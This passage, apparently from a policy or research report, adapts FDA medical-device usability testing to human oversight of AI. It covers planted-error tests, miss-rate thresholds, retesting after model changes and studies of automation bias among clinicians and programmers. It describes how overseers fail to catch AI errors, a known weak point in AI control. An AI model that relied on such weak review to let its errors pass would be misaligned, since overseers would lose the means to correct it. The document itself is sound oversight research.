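Testing against an absolute criterion, such as a miss rate below 5%, shows whether overseers catch as many errors as the company planned for, but the company needs comparisons to tell whether it would do better without the overseers or without the AI.

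The model in the example would release 200 serious errors a month without overseers and 60 with them, plus any errors that the overseers introduce. If 5% of the 980 false rejections led somebody to replace a correct output with a seriously wrong one, that would add 49 errors, for a total of 109, and the overseers would still be worth having. If 15% did, that would add 147, and the total of 207 would be higher than with no oversight at all. A test that stops at the overseer's decision can't detect these added errors, because it doesn't record what happens to the rejected output.

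It is often easy for an AI with overseers to do better than the AI alone. If the overseers introduced no errors of their own, catching one error in ten would be enough. Doing better than people working alone can be harder. Suppose that, before the hospital bought the model, physicians wrote the same 10,000 summaries themselves and made serious errors in 0.4% of them, or 40 a month. Under the new arrangement, 60 serious errors a month get through, so patients are worse off, even though the overseers remove 70% of the model's errors. If the physicians had made serious errors in 1% of the summaries, or 100 a month, the new arrangement would be an improvement.

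Neither comparison can replace the absolute criterion, because a process can be better than a very bad one and still be unsafe. It may also be impossible to measure people alone where an agent does more work than any human team could. But when a company replaces an existing human process, the comparison with people alone probably matters most to the public.

Comparisons also need more trials than many people expect. A tester needs about 294 independent trials per condition to distinguish a 20% miss rate from a 30% one, using the conventional 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The number falls if the same people work on the same cases under both conditions, because differences between people and between cases then largely cancel out.

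FDA already relies on studies of this kind for software that helps doctors read medical images. In a multi-reader, multi-case study, several radiologists (the readers) interpret the same set of scans with and without the software. In the fully crossed version, every reader interprets every scan both ways. Readers may record an opinion before looking at the software's marks, or they may do the two readings several weeks apart, to give them time to forget the scans. The investigators establish the correct diagnosis separately, for example from biopsies or an expert panel, and usually include a much higher proportion of scans showing disease than a clinic would see.

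Readers often use a scale to rate how suspicious each scan looks. The investigators can plot the detection rate against the false alarm rate at every cut-off on that scale. The area under the curve is the probability that a reader gives a randomly chosen scan with disease a higher rating than a randomly chosen scan without it. Guessing gives an area of 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. On the usual assumptions, a d′ of 2.12 corresponds to an area of about 0.93. The investigators compare the areas with and without the software. Their analysis treats both the readers and the scans as samples from larger populations, so it accounts for correlations between results from the same reader and between results for the same scan.

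An oversight test can borrow most of this design, but the average result can hide overseers' failure to catch the AI's errors. Suppose that 100 scans show disease and the software correctly marks 95 of them. Without the software, readers find 80 of the 100, including four of the five that the software misses. With the software, they find 93 of the 95 marked scans but only one of the five unmarked ones. Their overall detection rate rises from 80% to 94%, but their rate on the scans the software misses falls from 80% to 20%.

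Testers should analyse the AI's errors separately and include enough of them for that analysis. With only five scans with AI errors, 15 readers would supply 75 trials, but all on the same five errors.

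## Finding the causes of missed errors and retesting

A count of misses can show that oversight has failed its criterion, but not what the company should change. Several physicians may approve the same dangerous dose for different reasons, and a change that helps one of them may not help the others. The testers therefore trace each miss to its cause, make a change and test again.

### The interview after a miss

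During the session, observers record use errors, close calls, repeated attempts and signs of confusion. FDA tells them to save their questions until the participant has finished every scenario. In a test of AI oversight, a close call might occur when a physician signs a faulty summary and retracts it seconds later, or when an engineer presses "approve" and then cancels. Close calls don't count as misses, but they need the same investigation as misses because the next person may be slower to correct the mistake.

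The interviewer asks open, neutral questions and accepts every answer without judgement. FDA's example questions start with the participant's opinion of the device overall, then cover any trouble they had, and finally particular errors: "What happened? How did that happen?" A question such as "Didn't you check the chart?" suggests an answer and sounds like blame.

When interviewing overseers, an extra precaution is to play back the recording of their screen and ask how they dealt with the summary before revealing the error. A physician who has just learned that a dose was wrong will look for a reason she missed it, and may sincerely give one that had nothing to do with the miss. The recording also helps because she has read dozens of summaries and may not remember this one.

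Some participants can't explain why they missed an error, even when interviewed. Comparing them with people who caught the same error may reveal the cause. If everyone who caught a wrong dose scrolled down the chart and no one who missed it did, the chart panel is the likely cause, regardless of what participants remember. The successful participants need an interview too, because FDA observes that people more often perform the critical tasks correctly and then point out something confusing that could have caused an error.

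The testers then consider how much harm each problem could cause, which determines what the company fixes first. They should assume that nobody else would intervene. A pharmacist might well question 25 mg of morphine, but the hospital claimed that the physician would catch it.

### A worked example with invented results

In an invented example, the hospital tests 15 physicians on its discharge summaries. Each reviews 40 summaries, eight of which contain a planted error, so there are 120 trials with an error. The screen shows the draft beside the medication chart, but the hospital has not adopted most of the other measures in its risk table. The physicians miss 12 errors, or 10%, which is above the hospital's limit of 5%. There is also one close call. The retests use new errors and 15 new physicians, because the first group knows where the errors were.

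| What the observers saw | What the physicians said | Cause | Change | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four signed for 25 mg of morphine without scrolling down the chart | They thought they had seen the whole chart | Interface: the panel showed six drugs and no sign that there were more | Charted dose appears beside each drafted dose | No misses in 60 trials |
| Three signed a summary that left out a penicillin allergy | They would have had to open another program to check | Information: the screen did not show recorded allergies | Ordinary software copies allergies from the record, and the model no longer writes them | Technical check of the copying; no user test |
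| Two signed for methotrexate every day instead of once a week, which can be fatal | They believed the system had already checked how often to take each drug | Training: the video said the system "checks doses" | First a corrected video, then a block that only a pharmacist can lift | Two of 15 still missed it after the new video; the block stopped every such order |
| Two took a phone call, resumed below the drug list and missed a wrong dose | They were sure they had finished the drugs | Workload: frequent interruptions, and no sign of where they had stopped | After a pause, the screen returns to the start of the drug list | No misses in 60 trials with the same interruptions; one close call |
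| One doubted a dose but signed anyway | At work she would have phoned the ward, but she thought nobody would answer in a test | Test conditions | No change to the screen; a colleague answers the phone | Three physicians phoned, and none signed a dose they doubted |
| One corrected the letter and noticed the old dose in the drug table just before sending (close call) | She had not known that the dose appeared twice | Interface: two separate entries for one dose | One field supplies both places | No misses or close calls |

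Some causes overlap. The physicians who lost their place were busy, but a better screen would still have helped them. The hospital can't prevent phone calls from interrupting them, so it changes the screen. Similarly, in one of FDA's sample analyses, a user who was interrupted left several patient data fields blank, and the proposed fix is an alert about the empty fields.

The hospital should still include the misses it has explained in the old screen's miss rate, because explaining a miss only gives the hospital an idea of what to change. The new screen has to meet the 5% limit in new trials, without counting results from the old one.

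Each change could cause new mistakes, so the retest should include other kinds of error as well as wrong doses. When a maker changes a device already on the market to fix known problems, FDA also suggests showing participants the old and new versions and asking whether the change would prevent the error and whether it could cause a different one.

### False alarms, skipped steps and test artefacts

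FDA gives a hypothetical example of a user who ignored an overheating warning because repeated false alarms had taught them to distrust it. Physicians could learn the same distrust if software flagged every difference between the draft and the chart, even when one said "paracetamol" and the other "acetaminophen", which are the same drug. Telling physicians to take flags seriously would do little good while most flags were trivial. FDA wants a validation test of each proposed remedy.

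FDA would accept the remaining risk from users who knowingly skip the disinfectant wipe before a glucose test. The risk from an engineer who knowingly approves scripts without opening them would be harder to accept, because approval without review provides no protection, while a glucose meter still measures glucose if the user skips the wipe. There are also usually more fixes to try, such as showing the script's effects on the approval screen or removing the agent's permission to run it.

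In FDA's third case, a participant didn't check the expiry date on a component because he didn't expect a test to include expired parts. FDA calls this a test artefact, meaning an error caused by conditions that differ from actual use, and requires no change to the device. It warns that if a report explains many errors this way, the test may have been too unrealistic and may need repeating.

This explanation would be easy to abuse in AI oversight, because almost anyone who misses a planted error could say, "I didn't expect it to be wrong." The testers need to know whether the person would expect the same thing at work. The physician who didn't phone the ward was reacting to the test, since she knows that someone answers on a real ward. But a physician who assumed that the software had already checked the summary would probably assume the same at work. That miss should count because it reflects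 automation bias. If the testers can't tell, they can settle the question by planting errors in live work.

### Approval without reading

Sometimes the log shows that an overseer approved something without reading all of it. A 400-word summary takes well over a minute to read, so a physician who signs it after four seconds can't have finished it. The company might argue that this is abnormal use, and therefore outside the maker's responsibility, because the instructions told her to read every summary and she chose not to.

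According to Research Collective, the August 2026 revision defines abnormal use as a conscious, deliberate act or omission that violates normal use and that the maker cannot reasonably do more to control through the interface. Like the 2016 definition, this one excludes behaviour the maker could reasonably have designed against.

The physician's four-second signature broke the instructions and may have been deliberate, but the maker might reasonably have prevented it by reducing what she had to read or having ordinary software compare the doses. Skimming the work of a system that is nearly always right is also a foreseeable habit, and FDA expects makers to design against such habits. Article 14, which Langer and colleagues reprint in full, similarly requires oversight to address risks from "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as well as from intended use.

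The maker has a better defence when the fault lies in the workload. If a hospital gives physicians 15 seconds per summary, they can only skim, and redesigning the screen won't fix that. The hospital, as the deployer, is then responsible, although the maker could still state how much time a review needs and have the software warn when the queue leaves less than that.

An engineer who writes a program to press "approve" on every request comes closer to abnormal use. But once the maker learns that many engineers do this, it has a weaker case for calling it abnormal, because it can expect more to do so and look for a way to block the program. Unread approvals should therefore count as use errors by default, and a company that wants to exclude one should first have to show what it tried to do to prevent it.

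### Human review in the order of remedies

FDA ranks remedies in an order taken from ISO 14971. For AI oversight, the safest remedy is a design in which the error can't occur or can't do harm, such as an agent account with no right to delete production data. Protective measures come next, such as a block on daily methotrexate, and information and training come last. FDA also puts better readability in the first group, so moving the charted dose next to the drafted one counts as a design change, though it works only if the physician looks.

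In another of FDA's sample analyses, a user setting up a dialysis machine swaps the fresh and used fluid because the connectors are identical. More distinctive labels would need another user test, but connectors that fit only the correct port would not, because they make the wrong connection impossible. For the same reason, the hospital can stop testing physicians on allergies once software copies them from the record, but has to keep testing them on doses.

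Human review ranks low in this order because it depends on someone paying attention at the right moment, much as training depends on someone remembering it. A company that names human review as its safeguard against a critical AI error should therefore first explain why it couldn't prevent the error or block it automatically.

Human review can catch errors that nobody foresaw, which an automatic block can't stop. A physician may notice that a letter describes a man as pregnant, even if nobody wrote a rule for it. Review is therefore most valuable as a supplement to automatic measures, for the errors they can't cover. FDA's first group also includes automating functions that people often get wrong, but that advice needs care when the automation is another AI model. A hospital can check software that only copies an allergy list, but a second AI model that reviews the first would make its own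 mistakes, and somebody would have to oversee it too.

The methotrexate row shows why FDA does not accept a promise of additional training without new data. Participants in a validation test have already had the training that real users get, and some still made the error, so more of that training may not help. The hospital's corrected video was accurate and sensible, but two of the 15 physicians still missed the error, the same number as before. Without a retest, the hospital would have recorded the problem as solved.

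FDA also does not accept a promise to fix a known design flaw in a later version if the maker could reduce or eliminate it now. AI companies may be especially tempted to make this promise because a new model is often only months away, but in the meantime the physicians are signing summaries from the current model.

### When to accept residual risk

No design prevents every error, and FDA accepts that some risk will remain. If serious use errors persist, the maker has to analyse them well and show that reducing them further is impossible or impractical, and that the device's benefits outweigh the remaining risk.

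Suppose that after all the hospital's changes, physicians still occasionally miss a wrong dose that looks plausible because it matches an out-of-date chart. The hospital has already tried showing the date of each prescription, and calling the ward about every drug would take longer than writing the letter by hand. If the miss rate is within its limit, the hospital could reasonably accept the remaining risk. It should name this kind of error in the oversight claim so that nobody assumes physicians catch it reliably.

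The benefit has to come from actual use of the AI system. If the summaries save each physician an hour a day and contain no more serious errors than handwritten ones, the hospital has a case for using them, but it probably doesn't if they save ten minutes and the errors are worse. Cost can make a fix impractical, but a company that rejects a fix for this reason should state the cost, so that others can judge whether the fix is impractical or only inconvenient.

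### When a result expires

A validation result applies to one combination of model, interface, working conditions and people. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) lists questions for documenting compliance with the AI Act, including how a company reassesses oversight when the model, data or interface changes.

A new model version can change the kinds of error that overseers face. Suppose the old model wrote wrong doses and the new one writes correct doses but sometimes invents a follow-up appointment. The old test didn't measure whether physicians would notice an invented appointment. Before retesting anyone, the hospital should evaluate the new model and compare its errors with those in the test.

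Interface changes are easier to notice, but they may come from software other than the AI tool. For example, an update to the hospital's record system could move the chart to another tab. Working conditions can also change gradually as a hospital takes on more patients without adding physicians.

A lower error rate can also invalidate the result, because people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. This applies if the new model makes the same errors a tenth as often, even though nothing on the screen looks different. The company should therefore record the error rate used in the test and retest if the real rate falls well below it.

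### Loss of skill among overseers

Overseers' skills may also change. A physician who has not written a discharge summary for two years may get worse at spotting what is missing from one. The most direct medical evidence of this comes from colonoscopy, where software marks possible polyps on the video and the doctor has to find any that it misses.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, summarises a study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres. It covered 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI, in the three months before and after the centres introduced it. The doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the introduction and 22.4% after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

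The study compared two periods without assigning doctors at random, so something else may have changed between them. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects the published criticisms. Patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection, and the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking for growths. Two related measures, the number of adenomas per examination and the detection of advanced growths, did not fall significantly.

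A newer trial in Norway found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors before, during and after a period with AI. The doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 29.7% of examinations before they used AI and in 30.0% after they stopped. Six doctors did worse afterwards, five did better and two stayed about the same.

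The two studies don't necessarily conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once doctors stop using the AI. Even so, it could still affect overseers, because they keep using the AI. The Norwegian result is also consistent with a moderate decline. For the six experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times the odds before, with a 95% interval from 0.76 to 1.12. At the lower end, their detection rate would have fallen from 28.3% to about 23%.

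Experiments outside medicine mostly point towards some loss, but they measure different things:

- *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports randomised experiments with 1,222 people on mathematics and reading. After 10 to 15 minutes with an AI assistant, they did worse without it and gave up more often than people who had never had it. So short a session is more likely to have changed their effort than their skill.
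- *Brainrot* (2026) describes a study by Shen and Tamkin of 52 software engineers. Those with AI access were weaker at reading and debugging code, both of which matter for checking a coding agent's work. But they were novices, so the study shows slower learning and not the loss of a skill they already had.
- *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarises a four-week study of people verifying claims with AI. Their accuracy on new claims immediately after using it declined over the weeks, but the study had no comparison group that worked without AI.

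None of these studies tracked how well overseers catch an AI system's errors over months of use. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes that a company give a checking tool to its teams in random order, then compare how well teams that have had it for different lengths of time catch planted errors. This would help separate lost skill from other changes over the same period.

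The evidence is too mixed to predict how much skill an overseer will lose, but it is strong enough to justify retesting. If the Polish result is real, a decline can appear within three months, and a yearly test would find it late. Training may not readily fix the decline. Yuichi Mori of the University of Oslo, who worked on both colonoscopy studies, says in Scientific American that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now".

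### FDA's submission categories

Langer and colleagues raise the objection that repeated testing may cost too much. Device makers have similar worries, and FDA addressed some of them in FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions* (2026), final guidance that it issued in May and began to apply on 1 August. The guidance is not binding. It sorts applications into three categories by means of four questions, which FDA calls decision points:

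- **A.** Is this a modification of an existing device? A maker with an entirely new device skips to C.
- **B.** Has the maker changed the interface, users, uses, environment, training or labelling? If not, the application is in Category 1.
- **C.** Does a new device have critical tasks, or does the modification add or affect any? If not, it is in Category 2.
- **D.** Given the interface's history of use, its complexity and the adequacy of existing safeguards, should the maker submit validation test data? If not, it is in Category 2; if so, Category 3.

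A Category 1 application needs only a conclusion and a short summary. Category 2 adds a description of the users and interface, known problems with use, and a reason for not submitting test data. Category 3 requires the full risk analysis and validation results. In FDA's examples, an implanted pump with a larger reservoir is in Category 2 because no critical task changes. Replacing the pump's monochrome programming screen with a colour touchscreen puts the application in Category 3.

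FDA added decision point D after the 2022 draft, in which any new or affected critical task led straight to Category 3. Strochlic (2026), in *Key Updates in the Final FDA Guidance*, welcomes the change because a well-supported justification can now sometimes replace new test data, and makers can reuse earlier results. Lenz (2026), in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information*, is less sure that it will save work. She expects FDA's reviewers to keep asking for test results and thinks more makers may have to run tests.

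Overseers' screens would probably often fall into Category 3. FDA treats interfaces for monitoring or programming as complex, and humanfactors.ca's *Decision Point D and Other Changes* lists novel technology and more severe possible harm among the other reasons for validation testing.

### Whether tiers make retesting affordable

Strictly speaking, the categories don't answer the cost objection. FDA's Andrea Fiala stressed at the July briefing that they determine what a maker sends to the agency, not how much it tests.

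A company could still borrow the questions to decide how much to retest, but it would have to add one about the AI's errors. Decision point B doesn't mention the algorithm, which is how a lesion detector that may miss different lesions ends up in Category 1. If FDA regulated the discharge-summary tool as a device, the categories and the tests might compare as follows:

| Change | Probable category | What the hospital should do |
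|---|---|---|
| New model, same screen | 1 | Evaluate the model; retest physicians if the kinds or frequency of errors have changed |
| Letter now includes a map of the clinic | 2 | Record why no critical task is affected |
| Chart moves to a separate tab | 3 | Retest the tasks that depend on the chart |
| No change, but physicians have used the tool for a year | No application | Check for loss of skill with a small set of new planted errors |

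The first and last rows matter most for oversight, and they are the ones in which the categories would prompt the least work.

Testing takes a modest amount of staff time. In the worked example, 15 physicians each spent about two hours on 40 summaries, or 30 hours in all, plus perhaps half an hour each for interviews. A retest of one task with 12 summaries would take nine hours in all. Preparing the cases probably takes more work, since experts have to agree on the correct answers and overseers shouldn't see the same errors twice. A provider could build one collection of cases for all its customers, so that each doesn't have to prepare its own.

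If the hospital keeps planting errors, it can tell when it needs a larger test. If each of the 15 physicians meets one planted error a week, the hospital gets 60 trials every four weeks. Assuming independent trials, a true miss rate of 5% would produce seven or more misses in only about 3% of four-week periods. A rate of 15% would do so in about 82% of them. The hospital could investigate whenever it sees seven or more misses in four weeks. It would still need to test new kinds of error separately after a model update.

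Tiers help least in organisations with only two or three overseers, or where the provider updates the model every few weeks without telling anyone. A small clinic can't produce 60 trials a month, and a hospital can't respond to an update it doesn't know about. Small organisations would have to pool their results or rely more on automatic blocks. The provider would have to announce updates and describe how the errors had changed.

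## Testing people who review model outputs

The device method suits the review of finished outputs better than it suits other kinds of AI oversight. A discharge summary, a marked-up scan or a block of code is a separate case that stays the same while the overseer examines it. Testers can show the same case to fifteen people, then show it to new participants after a redesign. If they establish the correct answer beforehand, they can score every response as a catch, a miss, a correct acceptance or a false rejection.

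Researchers have run many experiments on people who review model outputs, mostly doctors and programmers. The results give a rough idea of how many wrong outputs people catch and which aids are likely to help, though none of the experiments was a validation test of a product.

### Clinicians who received wrong advice

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026), an economic model of liability for AI oversight, cites a finding that automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors clinicians made with an AI's help. The finding comes from Wang and colleagues (2023), who asked 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals to look for a torn knee ligament on 200 MRI scans. Each clinician read all the scans twice, two weeks apart, once with an AI's diagnosis and once without. The AI was wrong about 9% of the time, and none of its errors were planted.

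The 45.5% is a share of the errors clinicians made with the AI, not a miss rate. They made 290 errors in 8,000 readings with it, and in 132 of these the AI was wrong and the clinician had read the scan correctly without it. Without the AI they had made about 1,000 errors, so automation bias accounts for nearly half of a much smaller total. Bauer treats the result as a failure that Article 14 anticipates and cannot prevent. Yet the clinicians' accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4% with the AI, which Gaube and colleagues would call synergy because it exceeds the AI's own 91% as well.

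Even 132 may overstate the number of errors the AI caused. In roughly 60 readings, clinicians did the reverse, changing a wrong answer to the right one even though the AI was wrong. People who read a scan twice sometimes change their minds for reasons unrelated to the AI, so some of the 132 errors would probably have happened anyway.

On the scans that the AI got wrong, the clinicians were right 67% of the time when they saw its diagnosis and 77% of the time when they didn't. This is the most useful result for a test of oversight. They rejected fewer than 1% of the AI's correct diagnoses. The researchers later interviewed 20 of the clinicians, who all denied that the AI had misled them.

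*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists did much worse. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, about 80% of the ratings were too. When it was wrong, inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 20% of the time, moderately experienced readers 25% and very experienced readers 46%. The researchers made up the suggestions, so the experiment measures how radiologists respond to supposed AI advice, not how well they oversee a real system.

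Training does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* is a 2025 randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. The score also covers the three cases with correct advice, so the drop on the three with errors may have been about twice as large. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training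 helped.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions. They first answered alone, then saw an AI assistant's answer with the passages it cited, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The assistant was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. The physicians had been right on their own in 48 of those 92 but kept the right answer in only 31, so they ended up right in about a third of them.

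The study closest to the hospital's discharge summary case is by Biro and colleagues (2025). Physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients, some with planted errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that the physicians caught only a quarter to a third of the factual errors and about the same share of the omissions.

### Programmers and teaching experts

Programmers do not seem much better at this than doctors. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) describes an experiment in which 86 Python programmers judged assertions, statements that a program should always satisfy, such as "the refund never exceeds the price". They accepted 74% of the correct assertions but recognised only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both judgements. That corresponds to a d′ of about 0.6, compared with 2.12 for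 the hypothetical Dr Adams.

Security flaws are even harder to catch because the programmer may not be looking for them. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) covers 14 sessions in which developers worked with an AI coding assistant. Only two developers caught security problems that the task had not mentioned. One saw at once that any user could edit anyone else's profile. The other asked the assistant whether there were further security concerns and learned from its answer about a kind of attack they had not thought of.

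*EduPanel* (2026) tested experts who checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos. About a quarter of the assessments contained planted errors. The experts caught 44% of these and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct assessments. They changed their own ratings at similar rates when the AI was wrong (21%) and when it was right (17%), so the final ratings alone would not have shown who noticed an error.

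The table puts these results on a common footing as far as possible. Several figures are calculated from the published counts.

| Test | Participants | Wrong outputs | Wrong outputs caught | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 40 clinicians | 9% | 67% | Under 1% |
| Mammograms | 27 radiologists | 30% | 20% to 46%, by experience | 18% to 20% |
| Dermatology questions | 46 physicians | 12.5% | 34% | 10% |
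| Written cases | 44 physicians | 50% in one group | Score fell by 14 points | – |
| Patient messages | Physicians | – | A quarter to a third | – |
| Code assertions | 86 programmers | – | 49% | 26% |
| Teaching videos | Teaching experts | 25% | 44% | 10% |

For the medical questions and scans, "caught" means that the participant's final answer was right although the AI's was wrong.

### How close these studies come to a validation test

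A validation test needs representative users, all the critical tasks, the final interface and realistic conditions. These studies best meet the requirement for representative users. The knee study included specialists, trainees and general orthopaedic doctors, all of whom see such injuries at work. The dermatology study is weaker on this point because its physicians came from 21 countries, so an American hospital could not assume its own staff would perform the same way. The programmers knew Python, but a company would still need to test the people who approve its code.

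The experiments covered few critical tasks. Each tested one kind of judgement, such as whether a ligament is torn, and stopped when the participant gave an answer. None tested whether participants went on to fix the error, for example by correcting a letter or blocking a command.

No study clearly used a product's final interface. The knee clinicians worked on a website built for the test, though the AI behind it was real. Some of the researchers held a patent on that AI. The radiologists' AI product did not exist. The dermatology physicians had to judge every citation before giving a final answer, which probably made them more careful than they would be at work.

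The largest gap is in the test conditions, since no participant had a queue of patients or a ringing phone. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised trials have used fixed written cases or structured tasks instead of a consultation that unfolds as the doctor asks questions. In the written-case trial, half the advice given to one group was wrong. Errors that frequent are easier to catch, so the detection rate in real practice could be lower. On the other hand, participants may have tried less hard because a missed error could not harm a patient.

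None of these studies could therefore support a claim about a particular workplace. The knee study comes closest, because its participants were plausible users and the AI's errors were real and occurred at their natural rate. If it used the finished interface and added a second stage in a working clinic, it could support a claim about that software and that injury. The patient-message study has the most realistic task, but its result applies only to the drafts and physicians it tested. The mammography study by Evans and colleagues, which planted cancers in live clinical work, had far better test conditions than any of these, but it did not test oversight of an AI.

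The studies are more useful for casting doubt on a claim. If a hospital says its physicians will catch 95% of dangerous doses because they are trained and careful, it has to explain why they would do so much better than the physicians in these experiments.

### Explanations, warnings and the order of information

Explanations often don't help overseers spot bad outputs, although many designers hope they will. Jabbour and colleagues found that biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that visual explanations did not remove the effect. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians who had seen a biased answer did no better after reading the model's reasoning, although the estimate is extremely imprecise. Poor explanations made the programmers who judged assertions less accurate and more confident.

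The dermatology study suggests why this happens. When the assistant was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 decisions if they thought none of the assistant's citations supported its answer, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. Chanda and colleagues think the cited passages often covered the right disease or drug but lacked the evidence needed to settle the question. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random. Convincing citations may have been more common on hard questions, which could explain part of the difference.

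Earlier research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) found more generally that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easier than solving the problem alone. On the discharge-summary screen, a link to a chart entry that merely mentions morphine could make the wrong dose look well supported. Showing the charted dose next to the drafted one makes the comparison easy.

Warnings have a weak record too. In the knee study, the screen showed the AI's confidence and marked low confidence with a colour, and the researchers had told the clinicians not to rely on the AI in those cases. But in the AI's lowest confidence range, the clinicians were less accurate with its diagnosis than without it. The researchers calculated that hiding the diagnosis for 16 doubtful scans would have prevented 42% of the cases in which the AI misled someone, while losing only 3% of the cases in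 which it corrected someone. They chose the 16 scans using the same data, and did not test the change on anyone. A later simulation, *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, found that hiding doubtful predictions helped when the human was more accurate than the AI, but not when the AI was more accurate.

Labelling an output as AI-generated may make reviewers look at it for longer. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four Python files. Humans had written all the code, but labels attributed parts of it to a fictional AI tool. The practitioners looked at labelled code for up to 60% longer, though their eye movements suggested they read it no more thoroughly. The researchers had planted faults to make the task realistic but did not score whether anyone found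 them, so the study does not show whether the extra time helped reviewers find faults.

Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer looks more promising. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which both physicians and laypeople deferred to the AI more when they saw its recommendation first. But the dermatology physicians all answered first and still changed a right answer to a wrong one in 17 of 48 decisions. Deciding first also means doing the work twice. A hospital could require it only for the dangerous parts, for example by having the physician enter the morphine dose from the chart before the draft appears.

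### A second model as critic

A company might also have a second AI model check the first one's output and pass its objections to the overseer. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best single system caught 71 and the worst 30, while all of them together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions. The benchmark did not count false alarms, so pooling objections from several systems may be less attractive than it looks.

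In software, the results depend heavily on which bugs are tested. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) finds that the best AI reviewers catch about a third of known defects. One AI reviewer wrote useful comments 78% of the time but detected only 8% of the defects, so a critic can seem helpful while missing most defects. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), a benchmark of 1,800 code reviews, the best agent caught 80% of the bugs that people had found before the code went into the main program, and 64% of those that people found only afterwards. The second figure matters more for oversight, because human reviewers had missed those bugs.

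These benchmarks test the critic alone, but an overseer may rely on the critic. Suppose a critic flags 70% of errors and an overseer working alone catches 50%. If the two miss errors independently, and the overseer accepts every correct flag, only 15% get through. If the overseer stops examining whatever the critic hasn't flagged, 30% get through. That is still better than having no critic, but the overseer catches none of the errors the critic misses. A validation test should therefore include the critic as part of the interface and plant some errors that it fails to flag.

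It may be sensible to have the physician look mainly for what the draft leaves out and let the critic concentrate on what the draft says. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tried five ways of getting AI models to notice what was missing from clinical notes, and none made them good enough to use. Human reviewers in the patient-message study caught omissions as often as other errors.

### When the correct answer is in dispute

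Scoring a test requires correct answers, which aren't always obvious, even for code. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated an experiment in which AI reviewers seemed to reject many correct programs. When Farrag's reviewers also had to explain and fix the code, they rejected 20.3% of the programs originally labeled correct. Farrag found defects in 79 programs that had already passed an audit of the labels, so some reviewers had apparently been marked wrong for correct rejections. With corrected labels, the figure was 5.9%.

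The same could happen to a human overseer. If a physician rejects a summary that the testers believed to be correct, the testers should have an expert recheck the summary before counting a false rejection. They should also recheck some of the cases where everyone agreed with the testers, or the corrections will all favour the overseers.

The knee study had an unusually solid standard for correct answers because surgeons had seen many of the ligaments during an operation. A panel of three specialists decided the other cases. Legal and administrative decisions seldom have a comparable standard. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that automation bias will be hard to prove in many oversight systems because it may be difficult or impossible to identify what the unbiased decision would have been.

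Experiments in these fields are also scarcer. One of the few, *Check the box!* (Kupfer and colleagues, 2023), found that the quality of people's hiring decisions depended on how thoroughly they verified an AI tool's preselection of candidates. Such an experiment needs candidates whose ranking is clear, but many real applicants are closely matched.

A benefits office could separate the AI's errors into two groups. Some are wrong by any reading, such as a letter that cites a repealed rule or ignores a payslip in the file. The office can plant and score these as usual. Others are matters of judgement, such as whether a claimant had a good reason for missing an appointment. For these, the office could ask several experienced officers to set the range of acceptable decisions, and count an output as an error only if it falls outside that range. It could leave the disputed cases in the test and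 record whether the overseer asks for a second opinion. But the result would not show that overseers catch unfair decisions in general.

### When checking takes as long as the work

Language models write fluently whether they are right or wrong, so an overseer can't rely on clumsy wording to spot errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests this could worsen automation bias, but found no study that tested the idea directly. It seems clear that the overseer has to check the content, which takes time.

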